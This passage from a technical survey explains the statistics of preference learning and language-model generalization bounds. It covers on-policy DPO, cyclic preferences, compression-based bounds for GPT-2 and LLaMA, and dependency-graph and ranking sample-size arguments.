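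*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler procedure with no bonus for uncertainty. The procedure uses direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model itself by maximum likelihood. The implied reward for a response is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for that response to the reference policy's. The reference policy is the language model from which preference training starts. In each round, the current model generates a new batch of response pairs, an annotator labels them, and the developer fits the next model to that batch alone. Given the current model, the pairs in a batch are independent, so a classical bound applies within each round, but the procedure discards the older data.

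Fresh batches help by improving coverage, which Kim and colleagues measure by how many times larger the variation in features can be under the target model than under the model that generates the data. If the two models' parameters are a distance $r$ apart, this constant is at most $e^{2r}$. Halving the distance from 3 to 1.5 lowers that bound from 403 to 20, so the next batch gives the developer more information about the target, and the error shrinks further. A learner restricted to pairs from the reference policy never gets this improvement. Kim and colleagues prove that for some targets it needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach error $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the initial coverage constant. The corresponding number they give for the procedure with fresh batches is $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

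The logarithmic formula can't hold for arbitrarily small errors. Each noisy label carries limited information about the parameters, so any method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, wherever the pairs come from. With $C=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and constants ignored, the two formulas give 400,000 comparisons from the reference policy and about 3,000 with fresh batches, a plausible saving. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the second formula gives about 7,000, but the noise in the labels makes a million necessary. Fresh batches still need far fewer comparisons than the billion that the first formula gives, because they stop poor coverage from multiplying the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term.

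The analysis also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the target is in the class, that its features are known and vary in every direction, and that each batch is larger than a threshold set by the coverage. In experiments on practical alignment tasks, Kim and colleagues found that fresh batches did better than fixed data. They also propose using an optimal design to choose part of the data before training. In their theory, this removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds.

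### When no reward function fits

All of these guarantees require the true preferences to be in the class. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows how a cycle can arise even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. A randomly chosen rater then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3.

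Maximum likelihood still returns a reward function, but that function depends on how the developer sampled responses. Munos and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the best Bradley–Terry reward reproduces each response's average win rate against responses from the sampling distribution. If no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, some other sampling distribution over the same responses gives different rewards. Applying this win-rate condition to the cycle gives the following rewards, shifted to sum to zero.

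| Share of A, B, C in the samples | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | −0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

A beats C in the second row and loses to it in the third, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both. More data from the same sampling distribution wouldn't show which order is right.

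Repeated rounds make this worse, because training changes the sampling distribution. Suppose the first reward model ranks A highest and the developer trains the language model to produce mostly A. The next reward model then ranks C highest, because C beats A. Training towards C makes B rank highest, and training towards B makes A rank highest again. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers have to relearn the reward model after each round. They recommend a preference model that takes both responses as input and can represent the cycle. With unlimited data and a flexible enough hypothesis class, its predictions don't depend on how the developer sampled the pairs. They concede that with finite data, its accuracy still depends on the sampling.

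If the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified and a developer keeps using it, a fit to all ten rounds approximates the reward function that best fits the mixture of past pairs. That function may rank the current model's responses wrongly, however large the sample. Fitting only the latest round removes this bias but leaves her with a tenth of the data.

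## Language-model training text as dependent data

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Each token depends on the ones before it, but documents by different authors are roughly independent, so the classical theorems apply to documents. OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, contains about 9 billion tokens. If its pages average 1,000 tokens, it has only about 9 million documents.

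### Counting documents

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) counted each document as one data point. The loss on a document is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next token, averaged over the document's tokens and measured in bits per token.

A plain union bound over all possible networks is useless, so they used a weighted one. Each model $h$ gets a weight $P(h)$, fixed before anyone sees the data, and the weights sum to at most 1. If each model may fail with probability $\delta P(h)$, the total is still at most $\delta$, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ takes the place of $\ln M$. With $m$ documents and losses that lie in a range of width $\Delta$, every model satisfies

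$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The weight $P(h)$ roughly halves with every extra bit in the model's compressed file, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 0.69 times the file size in bits. A network with many parameters can therefore have a tight bound if it compresses well.

The log-loss has no upper limit, but mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary gives it one. If the uniform guess has weight $\alpha$, the range of the loss is $\Delta=\log_2(1+(1-\alpha)V/\alpha)$. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, that is 18.8 bits, and the mixing raises the training loss by at most 0.15 bits.

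With 9 million documents, the last term of the bound stays below 2 bits only if the model fits in a file of at most 37 kilobytes. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so this allows 0.0024 bits per parameter. Lotfi and colleagues got close to this size with SubLoRA, which trains a short vector of numbers and computes every weight from that vector and a random seed. Their best bound for the smallest GPT-2 was 12.12 bits per token. This bound is non-vacuous, meaning that it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess, here $\log_2V=15.62$ bits. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the normally trained model. However, the normally trained model's bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous.

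### Counting tokens

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. Write $x_{<i}$ for the text before token $i$. For a model fixed in advance, consider the difference

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log_2p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]-\big(-\log_2p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})\big),$$

where $X_i$ is a fresh draw of the next token from the true distribution of text. Given the text so far, this difference has mean zero, so the sequence is a martingale difference sequence, as in the analysis of maximum likelihood with chosen inputs. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences without assuming independence. With the same weighted union bound, every model satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

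$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb E\big[-\log_2p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]\le\hat L(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is now the number of tokens. The left-hand side takes every context in the training text, draws a new next token for it, and averages the model's loss. The contexts themselves are not redrawn.

With 9 billion tokens, the same 2-bit allowance permits a file of 37 megabytes, or 2.4 bits per parameter for the smallest GPT-2. Developers routinely store weights at close to that precision, so the guarantee could apply to ordinary models.

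(Lotfi and colleagues also let $\alpha$ vary with the context, which makes the range depend on the text. Azuma's inequality doesn't directly allow this, but a union bound over a short list of values repairs the proof at almost no cost.)

### The bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA

They tried several ways to shrink the weight matrices of the smallest GPT-2 during training. LoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix to a random starting matrix, gave a bound of 7.85 bits. A Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from scaled copies of a small one, gave 8.03. Monarch matrices, which are products of two block-diagonal matrices with a reordering in between, gave 7.65. Rounding the published GPT-2's weights after training did slightly better than all of these. For the much larger LLaMA models, they used existing versions with about 2 bits per weight and measured the loss on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion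 tokens.

| Model | Compression | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | SubLoRA | 10.49 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124M | Rounding after training | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774M | Rounding after training | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2 bits per weight | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 2 bits per weight | 6.14 | 14.97 |

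(For LLaMA2-70B, the main text of the paper has 6.39 and the appendix has 6.14. The error rates printed beside 6.39 are those of the chat version, so 6.14 is probably correct.)

A loss of 4.28 bits means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the next token is about 1 in 19, compared with 1 in 32,000 for a uniform guess. The 70-billion-parameter model has a worse bound than the 7-billion-parameter one because its file is ten times as large and the corpus is the same. With $\alpha=0.1$, the last term of the bound is about 3.6 bits for the larger model and 1.2 for the smaller one.

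Beating a uniform guess is easy, since even a table of which token follows which, with no neural network, has a bound of 10.5 bits. Tables with longer contexts have worse bounds, 15.3 bits with two previous tokens and 22.4 with four, because they take so much space to store. A GPT-2 model restricted to four previous tokens reaches 7.9 bits, and using the full context of 1,024 tokens improves this only to 7.6. The bound therefore certifies that the model has learned much more than word frequencies, but it provides little evidence that the model uses long contexts well.

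### Using the variance of the loss

Azuma's inequality depends on the range of the loss, about 19 bits here, although most losses are much smaller. Freedman's inequality for martingales uses the variance instead, but that variance depends on the unknown distribution of text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a version that uses only observable quantities.

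Let $\ell_k$ be the loss on token $k$, and let $y_k$ be the average loss the model would have if its own predictions generated the token. The context determines $y_k$, so anyone with the model can compute it. Let $A_k=(y_k-\ell_k)/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is large enough that $A_k>-1$. For any $s$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb E[1+sA_k\mid x_{<k}]=1+s\,\mathbb E[A_k\mid x_{<k}]\le e^{s\,\mathbb E[A_k\mid x_{<k}]}.$$

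The product of the terms $(1+sA_k)e^{-s\mathbb E[A_k\mid x_{<k}]}$ therefore has expectation at most 1. Applying Markov's inequality and taking logarithms gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\big(\mathbb E[\ell_k\mid x_{<k}]-\ell_k\big)\le\frac{\Delta}{s}\Big[\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^nv(sA_k)\Big],\qquad v(x)=x-\ln(1+x).$$

For small $x$, $v(x)$ is about $x^2/2$, so the last sum measures how far the observed losses scatter around $y_k$. A union bound over a grid of values lets the user pick the best $s$ afterwards. Let $\mathcal C$ be the length of the model's code divided by the number of tokens, plus a negligible term for $\delta$ and the grid. The gap is at most $\Delta\mathcal C+S\sqrt{\mathcal C}$, where the loss variation $S$ is at most twice the root mean square of $\ell_k-y_k$. If the losses vary little, this bound shrinks in proportion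 to $\mathcal C$ rather than $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$.

After smoothing and rounding, the gap between the compressed model's expected loss and the original model's training loss is at most

$$\mathcal C\ln V+S\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\text{the loss added by rounding}.$$

Finzi and colleagues measure loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) and consider models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. At 3 bits per parameter, $\mathcal C$ is about 0.1, and they estimate the four terms at 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, a total of about 1.8. Their measurements of $S$ level off at 0.27, though, which would make the second term about 0.1. Azuma's inequality would give about 3 nats for the same file. The training loss is around 2 nats, and a uniform guess has a loss of 11.

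They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints, at 4 bits per parameter. They excluded the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding it to this precision failed. The loss variation fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $0.27+8337N^{-0.54}$, from 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion. This reduces the bound on the gap by less than 0.2 nats. The first and third terms add up to about 2 nats at every size, because tokens per parameter and bits per parameter are both fixed.

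The prediction that the gap will keep shrinking rests on a different estimate of the code length. It comes from a thought experiment in which a sender transmits the training text to a receiver who has an identical untrained model. The sender encodes each token with the current model, and then both copies train on it. The total message length is the area under the training loss curve, and the receiver ends up with both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the length of the text when encoded with the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model. If the loss follows the usual scaling law, with a term that falls like $D^{-\beta}$ in the number of tokens $D$ and $\beta\approx0.37$, this information grows only like $D^{1-\beta}$. Then $\mathcal C$ falls like $D^{-\beta}$ and the gap like $D^{-\beta/2}$, so ten times as many tokens would eventually reduce the gap by about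 35%.

This part isn't a guarantee, because the model may contain more information than Finzi and colleagues estimate, as they partly acknowledge. The subtraction requires the shortest possible encoding of the text given the model, but they use the model's own encoding, which may be longer. For the Pythia models, the estimate is also worse than counting 4 bits per parameter, and they expect it to become better than that only at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

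### What the bounds imply for new documents

Both token-level bounds average over contexts that occurred in the training text. If the corpus were a single billion-token log of chess games, a small model that predicted chess moves well would have a very low token-level bound, but that bound would not limit its loss on a news article.

For independent documents of equal length, the gap on new documents is the sum of two parts:

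$$\Big[\text{loss on new documents}-\text{expected loss on seen contexts}\Big]+\Big[\text{expected loss on seen contexts}-\text{training loss}\Big].$$

The token-level theorem bounds the second bracket. The first bracket compares an average over the training documents, with one number per document, to its expectation. Bounding this difference for every model with a file of a given size requires the document-level theorem again. For the 37-megabyte model and 9 million documents, that adds $2\times\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 63 bits, which makes the bound vacuous. A variance-based inequality would help if the expected loss differed little between documents, but this small variation would have to be shown for all the models at once.

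Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their bound doesn't cover different contexts, but argued that it is still informative. Many continuations are usually possible, so a model can't get a low expected loss just by storing the token that happened to come next. This argument deals well with that kind of memorisation, but not with every kind. They also report that an estimate of the bounded quantity is 97.9% correlated with accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% correlated with perplexity, a measure of prediction error. But this comparison covers only four sizes of GPT-2, and any two measures that improve steadily with size would be highly correlated.

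Sometimes a bound for the contexts seen in training is the relevant one. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and use a model to choose which changes to make. For models of antibody sequences, the paper reports bounds between 1.62 and 2.41 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for a uniform guess.

A developer can estimate the loss on new documents simply by holding some documents out of training. With 10,000 held-out documents, the inequality for a single fixed model has an error term of only 0.23 bits. The bounds above instead address why a model with so many parameters doesn't overfit its training text.

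*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) proves a bound for new documents under an assumed model of how text arises. In this model, each next-token probability depends on a rule common to all documents and on a context function that differs between documents. The error in learning the common rule shrinks with the number of documents $n$, and the error in inferring the context function shrinks with the document length. Learning how tokens relate to each other adds a term of order $V/n$, which is about 0.006 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 9 million documents, ignoring constants and logarithms. The training loss uses only the last token of each document, which makes the $n$ examples independent. Whether training on every token would speed up learning of the common rule is an open problem. The assumptions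 rule out next-token probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude, as they do in real text.

### A bound with a mixing matrix

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, also aim at new contexts, but they pay for the dependence explicitly. A model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens is a Markov chain whose states are the roughly $V^K$ possible contexts. Their risk is the average total variation distance between the model's next-token distribution and the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, they bound the expected risk by the average over the training contexts plus

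$$2\|\Gamma\|\sqrt{\frac{b\ln(2/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens and $b$ depends on the vocabulary, the size of the output weights and the smallest true next-token probability. The mixing matrix $\Gamma$ records how strongly a change in one context can affect later ones, and its norm is 1 if the contexts are independent.

But the contexts overlap, so changing one token alters every context that contains it. With a window of 1,024 tokens, $\|\Gamma\|$ is about 1,000 even if the tokens themselves are independent. Since the bound depends on $N/\|\Gamma\|^2$, 9 billion tokens would count as about 8,600.

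Nobody can compute the bound's training risk from text, because it requires the true next-token distribution. The bound also has no term for the size of the hypothesis class, so it suits a model fixed in advance. A large enough network could match the true distribution on every context in the training text and be wrong everywhere else, which would give it zero training risk but a large expected risk. Zekri and colleagues didn't evaluate this bound on pretraining data. They tested a related one by prompting models with sequences from known Markov chains. The errors of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B fell roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ with sequence length $N$, as predicted, but those of the Llama 2 models didn't.

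### Repeated documents

Web collections contain many copies and near-copies. Lotfi and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that independence depends on how one samples from a collection, not on how similar its contents are. That is correct if the target is another random draw from the same collection. A model that memorises a page will also do well on its other copies, and for this target that rightly counts as success. If the target is new pages from the web, copies have to be discounted as in the copied mail sample. If every page appeared ten times, 9 million documents would count as only 900,000.

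Copies affect the token-level bound differently. Once a copied page has begun, the earlier copy nearly determines each next token. If the expected loss is conditional on all the earlier text, the theorem remains true, but on copied passages the expected loss is the loss on text already seen, so memorising those passages lowers it. The 2024 paper avoids conditioning on earlier documents by assuming that documents are independent draws. Copies violate that assumption, and removing them restores it. In the example with ten copies of each page, removing the copies would raise the 37-megabyte model's figure from 2 bits to 6.3. The right discount for near-copies lies in between and depends on how much new text each one contains.

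### Which models the bounds cover

The published pretraining bounds cover GPT-2, the first two generations of LLaMA, and Pythia, all from 2023 or earlier. Lotfi and colleagues could compute the bound for LLaMA without knowing its training text because the union bound covers every model that can be stored in a short file, however it was trained. Anyone could do the same for a newer model with public weights.

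More recent work concerns later stages. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which answers can be checked automatically. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers choosing a prompt for a fixed model. A prompt of 100 tokens takes about 1,560 bits to specify, compared with about 300 million for the GPT-2 file above. But with 100 labelled examples and equal weight on every possible prompt, the bound on the error rate still exceeds 1. The paper therefore favours some prompts over others, using weights set before the examples are seen.

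## Grouped data and comparisons that share prompts, responses or raters

Preference comparisons often depend on one another because they share a prompt, a response or a rater. The time between them then makes little difference, so mixing coefficients are poorly suited to such data. But a developer usually knows which comparisons share something, and can use this knowledge to derive a bound.

### Colouring a dependency graph

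A dependency graph has a point for each of the $n$ observations, with lines joining points so that any two disjoint sets of observations with no line between them are independent. The survey *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) argues that it is often much easier to tell whether two observations depend on each other than to measure how strongly.

Now colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. All observations of one colour are then independent of each other. Suppose $\chi$ colours are enough and each covers $n/\chi$ observations. The training loss $\hat L$ of a fixed rule is the average of the $\chi$ training losses $\hat L_c$ within the colours. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so for any $\lambda>0$

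$$\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(\hat L-L)}\le\frac1\chi\sum_{c=1}^{\chi}\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(\hat L_c-L)}\le e^{\lambda^2\chi/(8n)}.$$

The second step needs independence only within a colour. Markov's inequality with $\lambda=4n\varepsilon/\chi$, applied in both directions, then gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat L-L|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\chi}.$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality with $n/\chi$ in place of $n$. Janson proved it in 2004 in a form that also covers colours of unequal size. In the copied mail sample, each group of ten copies needs ten colours, so $n/\chi$ is 1,000, the correct effective sample size. The union bound over a fixed list of rules works as before.

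Janson's version also allows fractional colourings, in which an observation may belong partly to several colours. For example, if five observations form a ring and each depends only on its two neighbours, an ordinary colouring needs three colours. A fractional colouring can instead give weight one half to each of the ring's five independent pairs. Each observation belongs to two pairs, so its total weight is 1. The five weights sum to 2.5, which is the smallest possible total and is called the fractional chromatic number $\chi_f$. Using $\chi_f$ instead of the ordinary chromatic number raises the effective sample size from 1.67 to 2.

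For infinite classes, Usunier, Amini and Gallinari proved a bound in 2005 that Zhang and Amini reproduce. With losses between 0 and 1, every member of the class satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+2\mathfrak R^*+\sqrt{\frac{\chi_f\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The complexity $\mathfrak R^*$ adds up the Rademacher complexities of the colours, because the proof can swap real examples for imaginary ones only within a set of independent examples. For linear functions with weights of norm at most $B$ and features of norm at most 1, $\mathfrak R^*$ is at most $B\sqrt{\chi_f/n}$. $L(h)$ is the expected loss on a new example independent of the whole training sample.

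Finding the smallest number of colours is computationally hard for a general graph, but *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* computes it exactly for the graphs that arise in ranking. For any graph, a developer can use the upper bound $\Delta+1$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours any example has. The same number appears in a bound for stable training algorithms. If leaving out any one example changes the loss on every input by at most $\beta$, the expected generalisation gap is at most $2\beta(\Delta+1)$. The factor $\Delta+1$ arises because the proof must remove an example and all its neighbours to make the fitted model independent of that example.

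Colouring treats any two labels joined by a line as if they were copies of each other. If 100 raters each label 100 comparisons and a developer joins all the labels from the same rater, she needs 100 colours, and her 10,000 labels count as only 100 independent ones. That count is right if each rater gives the same answer every time, but far too low if raters differ only a little.

### Pairs that share an item

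Comparisons between items form a graph in which each item is a point and each comparison is a line joining two points. Two comparisons depend on each other if they share an item. *Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (2013) uses the fact that colouring the dependency graph is equivalent to colouring these lines so that no two lines of the same colour share a point. By Vizing's theorem, if no item appears in more than k comparisons, k + 1 colours are enough. For example, if no response appears in more than three comparisons, four colours are enough, so 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of at least 2,500.

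Suppose a developer has 1,000 responses, each with a quality score from a different rater, and wants a rule that predicts which of two responses has the higher score. She can form 499,500 pairs and split them, as in a round-robin tournament, into 999 rounds of 500 pairs, with no response appearing twice in the same round. Each round is one colour, so the effective sample size is 500, half the number of responses.

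Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2018), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, reach the same figure by another route. A U-statistic is an average of some function over all pairs (or larger subsets) from an independent sample. For a rule $r$ and $n$ items, the share of misranked pairs

$$L_n(r)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbf 1[r\text{ misranks items }i\text{ and }j]$$

is one. It equals the average, over all orderings of the items, of the error on $n/2$ disjoint pairs, and Jensen's inequality again lets the bound for disjoint pairs carry over. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule with the lowest training error has an expected error within

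$$4\,\mathbb E[R_n]+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}}$$

of the best in the class, where $R_n$ is a Rademacher average over $n/2$ disjoint pairs.

Clémençon and colleagues point out that this bound would hold equally for someone who used 500 disjoint pairs and threw the other 499,000 away. To see what the extra pairs contribute, they split the error of the estimate into two parts. Let $h(i)$ be the probability that $r$ misranks item $i$ against a random other item, minus the overall error $L(r)$. Then

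$$L_n(r)-L(r)=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^nh(i)+W_n,$$

where $W_n$ has a variance of order $1/n^2$. The first part is an ordinary average over independent items, and extra pairs can't reduce it.

How much the extra pairs help therefore depends on whether some items are harder than others. If one response in ten is unusual and the rule misranks exactly the pairs that contain an unusual one, the 499,500 pairs estimate the error about as precisely as 528 independent pairs. If every response is equally likely to end up in a misranked pair, $h$ is zero and the pairs estimate the error as precisely as 499,500 independent pairs. Clémençon and colleagues assume that the variance of the first part is at most a constant times the $\alpha$-th power of the excess error over the best possible rule. This always holds with $\alpha=0$, but then it gives nothing new. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the rate for the excess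 error improves from $1/\sqrt n$ towards $1/n$.

These results apply to a new pair of responses from the same source, and they assume that each response has a single score that determines the outcome of all its comparisons. If a new rater judges each pair independently, every comparison counts toward the sample size in the maximum-likelihood theorem for chosen inputs, but the theorem covers only pairs like those the developer selected.

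### Weak influence on a network

Sometimes every observation depends on every other, but only slightly. Suppose 10,000 people form a circle of acquaintances and vote on whether a response is helpful. Each person approves with probability 0.8 if both neighbours approve, 0.5 if one does and 0.2 if neither does. Even votes on opposite sides of the circle are very weakly correlated, so a dependency graph has to join every pair, and colouring reduces the sample to a single observation.

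Dobrushin's condition handles this case. Define the influence of observation $j$ on observation $i$ as the most that a change in $Z_j$ alone can shift the distribution of $Z_i$, given all the other observations:

$$I_{j\to i}=\max\big\|\Pr(Z_i\mid\text{others})-\Pr(Z_i\mid\text{others with }Z_j\text{ changed})\big\|_{\text{TV}}.$$

The subscript denotes total variation distance. The condition requires the total influence on any one observation, $\max_i\sum_{j\ne i}I_{j\to i}$, to be below 1. In the circle, each neighbour can move a person's probability by 0.3, so the total is 0.6. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* proves that under this condition the usual complexity measures, such as Rademacher complexity and Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, still control the generalisation gap, with bounds that worsen only by constant factors.

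For the circle, the variance of the share of approvals is exactly $\sqrt{(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)}$ times its value for independent votes, where $\alpha$ is the total influence. At $\alpha=0.6$ this factor is 2, so the 10,000 votes give the same variance as 5,000 independent votes. The factor grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

When the total influence exceeds 1, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose everyone sees the overall share $s$ of approvals instead of two neighbours, and approves with probability $1/(1+e^{-3(2s-1)})$. Each person has a tiny influence on any other, but the total influence is about 1.5. The share of approvals then settles near 93% or near 7%, with equal chance, however many people vote. All the votes together therefore give an effective sample size of one for estimating the average approval across both outcomes.

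*Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) combines colouring with mixing by extending the online-learning proof from the discussion of mixing to data on a graph where dependence fades with distance. Observations of the same colour need only be far apart in the graph, rather than strictly independent, and the number of colours plays the role of the delay.

### Rankings of several responses

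Developers often ask a rater to rank $K$ responses to a prompt because this is faster than asking about each pair. A ranking of nine responses yields $9\times8/2=36$ comparisons, but if a rater puts A above B and B above C, the ranking of A above C follows.

OpenAI had this problem with InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a reward-model dataset with about 33,000 training prompts and four to nine ranked responses per prompt, which give 6 to 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Putting all the comparisons from a prompt into one batch element stopped the overfitting and considerably improved validation accuracy and log-loss. It also made training faster, because the model processed each response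 only once per ranking.

The paper's explanation is that shuffling makes the model train on the same response repeatedly. Each response takes part in up to $K-1$ separate updates, or eight for a ranking of nine, and the model already tended to overfit if it saw the same data twice. This explanation concerns the training procedure more than the sample size. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the shuffled and batched versions minimise the same average loss. Batching stops the optimiser from revisiting a response many times in one pass, but it doesn't change the number of independent labels.

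OpenAI's loss divides by the number of comparisons from each prompt, so it also changes the weights when $K$ varies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that prompts with more responses would dominate without this division. A ranking of nine responses would have six times the weight of a ranking of four.

How much is a ranking worth? The usual model is Plackett–Luce, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on:

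$$\Pr(\sigma\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,a_{\sigma(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,a_{\sigma(j)})}},$$

where $\sigma(k)$ is the response in place $k$. Under this model the order of any two responses follows Bradley–Terry. A developer can therefore maximise the likelihood of the full rankings, or split them into pairs and maximise the product of the pairwise probabilities as if the pairs were independent, as OpenAI did.

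Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse both methods for rewards of the form $r=\langle\theta,\varphi\rangle$ with $d$ known features. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\varphi-\varphi')(\varphi-\varphi')^\top$ over all compared pairs, and write $\|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. Then $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma$ is the root mean square error in the predicted reward differences on the training pairs. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, splitting into pairs gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

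$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}.$$

Here $n$ counts rankings, not comparisons, so 33,000 prompts with nine responses each give $n = 33{,}000$, not 1.2 million. The constant $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows. Splitting works because each pair on its own follows Bradley–Terry, so every ranking's gradient has mean zero at the true $\theta$, and gradients from different rankings are independent. Dependence within a ranking affects only how large its gradient can be.

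For the full likelihood, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root, which makes the bound 81 times as large when $K=9$. They believe the factor comes from a loose analysis. Their large-sample formulas support this view, since they give the full likelihood the smaller variance.

These formulas simplify when all the responses to a prompt are equally good. A full ranking then contains as much information about $\theta$ as $2(K-1-\tfrac12-\dots-\tfrac1K)$ independent comparisons of random pairs from the same responses. Splitting the ranking into pairs retains the equivalent of $3K(K-1)/(2(K+1))$ such comparisons.

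| Responses ranked | Comparisons | Worth when split into pairs | Worth with the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

So the 36 comparisons carry about as much information as 11 or 12 independent ones. Colouring gives a more conservative figure of 4, the largest number of disjoint pairs among nine responses. A developer who treated all 36 as independent would get standard errors too small by a factor of 1.8. If the Plackett–Luce model is right, the table's figures also suggest giving a ranking of nine about three times the weight of a ranking of four, which lies between OpenAI's equal weights and the six-to-one ratio without any correction.

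The full likelihood gains about 14% over splitting at $K=9$, but it depends more heavily on the Plackett–Luce model. A rater who starts by discarding the worst response doesn't follow that model in general, so the gain holds only if raters build their rankings from the top. Few developers know that their raters do this.

### The best of N candidates

Many developers keep only one pair per prompt. They generate $N$ responses, pick the best as the chosen response, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. If the prompts are independent, so are the pairs, and the effective sample size is the number of pairs. But the two responses within each pair are dependent because they are selected from the same $N$ candidates, and this dependence changes what the reward model learns.

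Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, compare this with a version in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw. They assume that a hidden reward ranks all responses without ties and that the annotator always finds the best candidate. In the independent version, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with the reward

$$r(x,y)=\ln\frac{P_{\text{best of }N}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant},$$

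where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution that generates the candidates. This reward ranks responses in the same order as the hidden one. If no single response is common, it is approximately $(N-1)\ln F(y)$, where $F(y)$ is the share of candidates that are no better than $y$.

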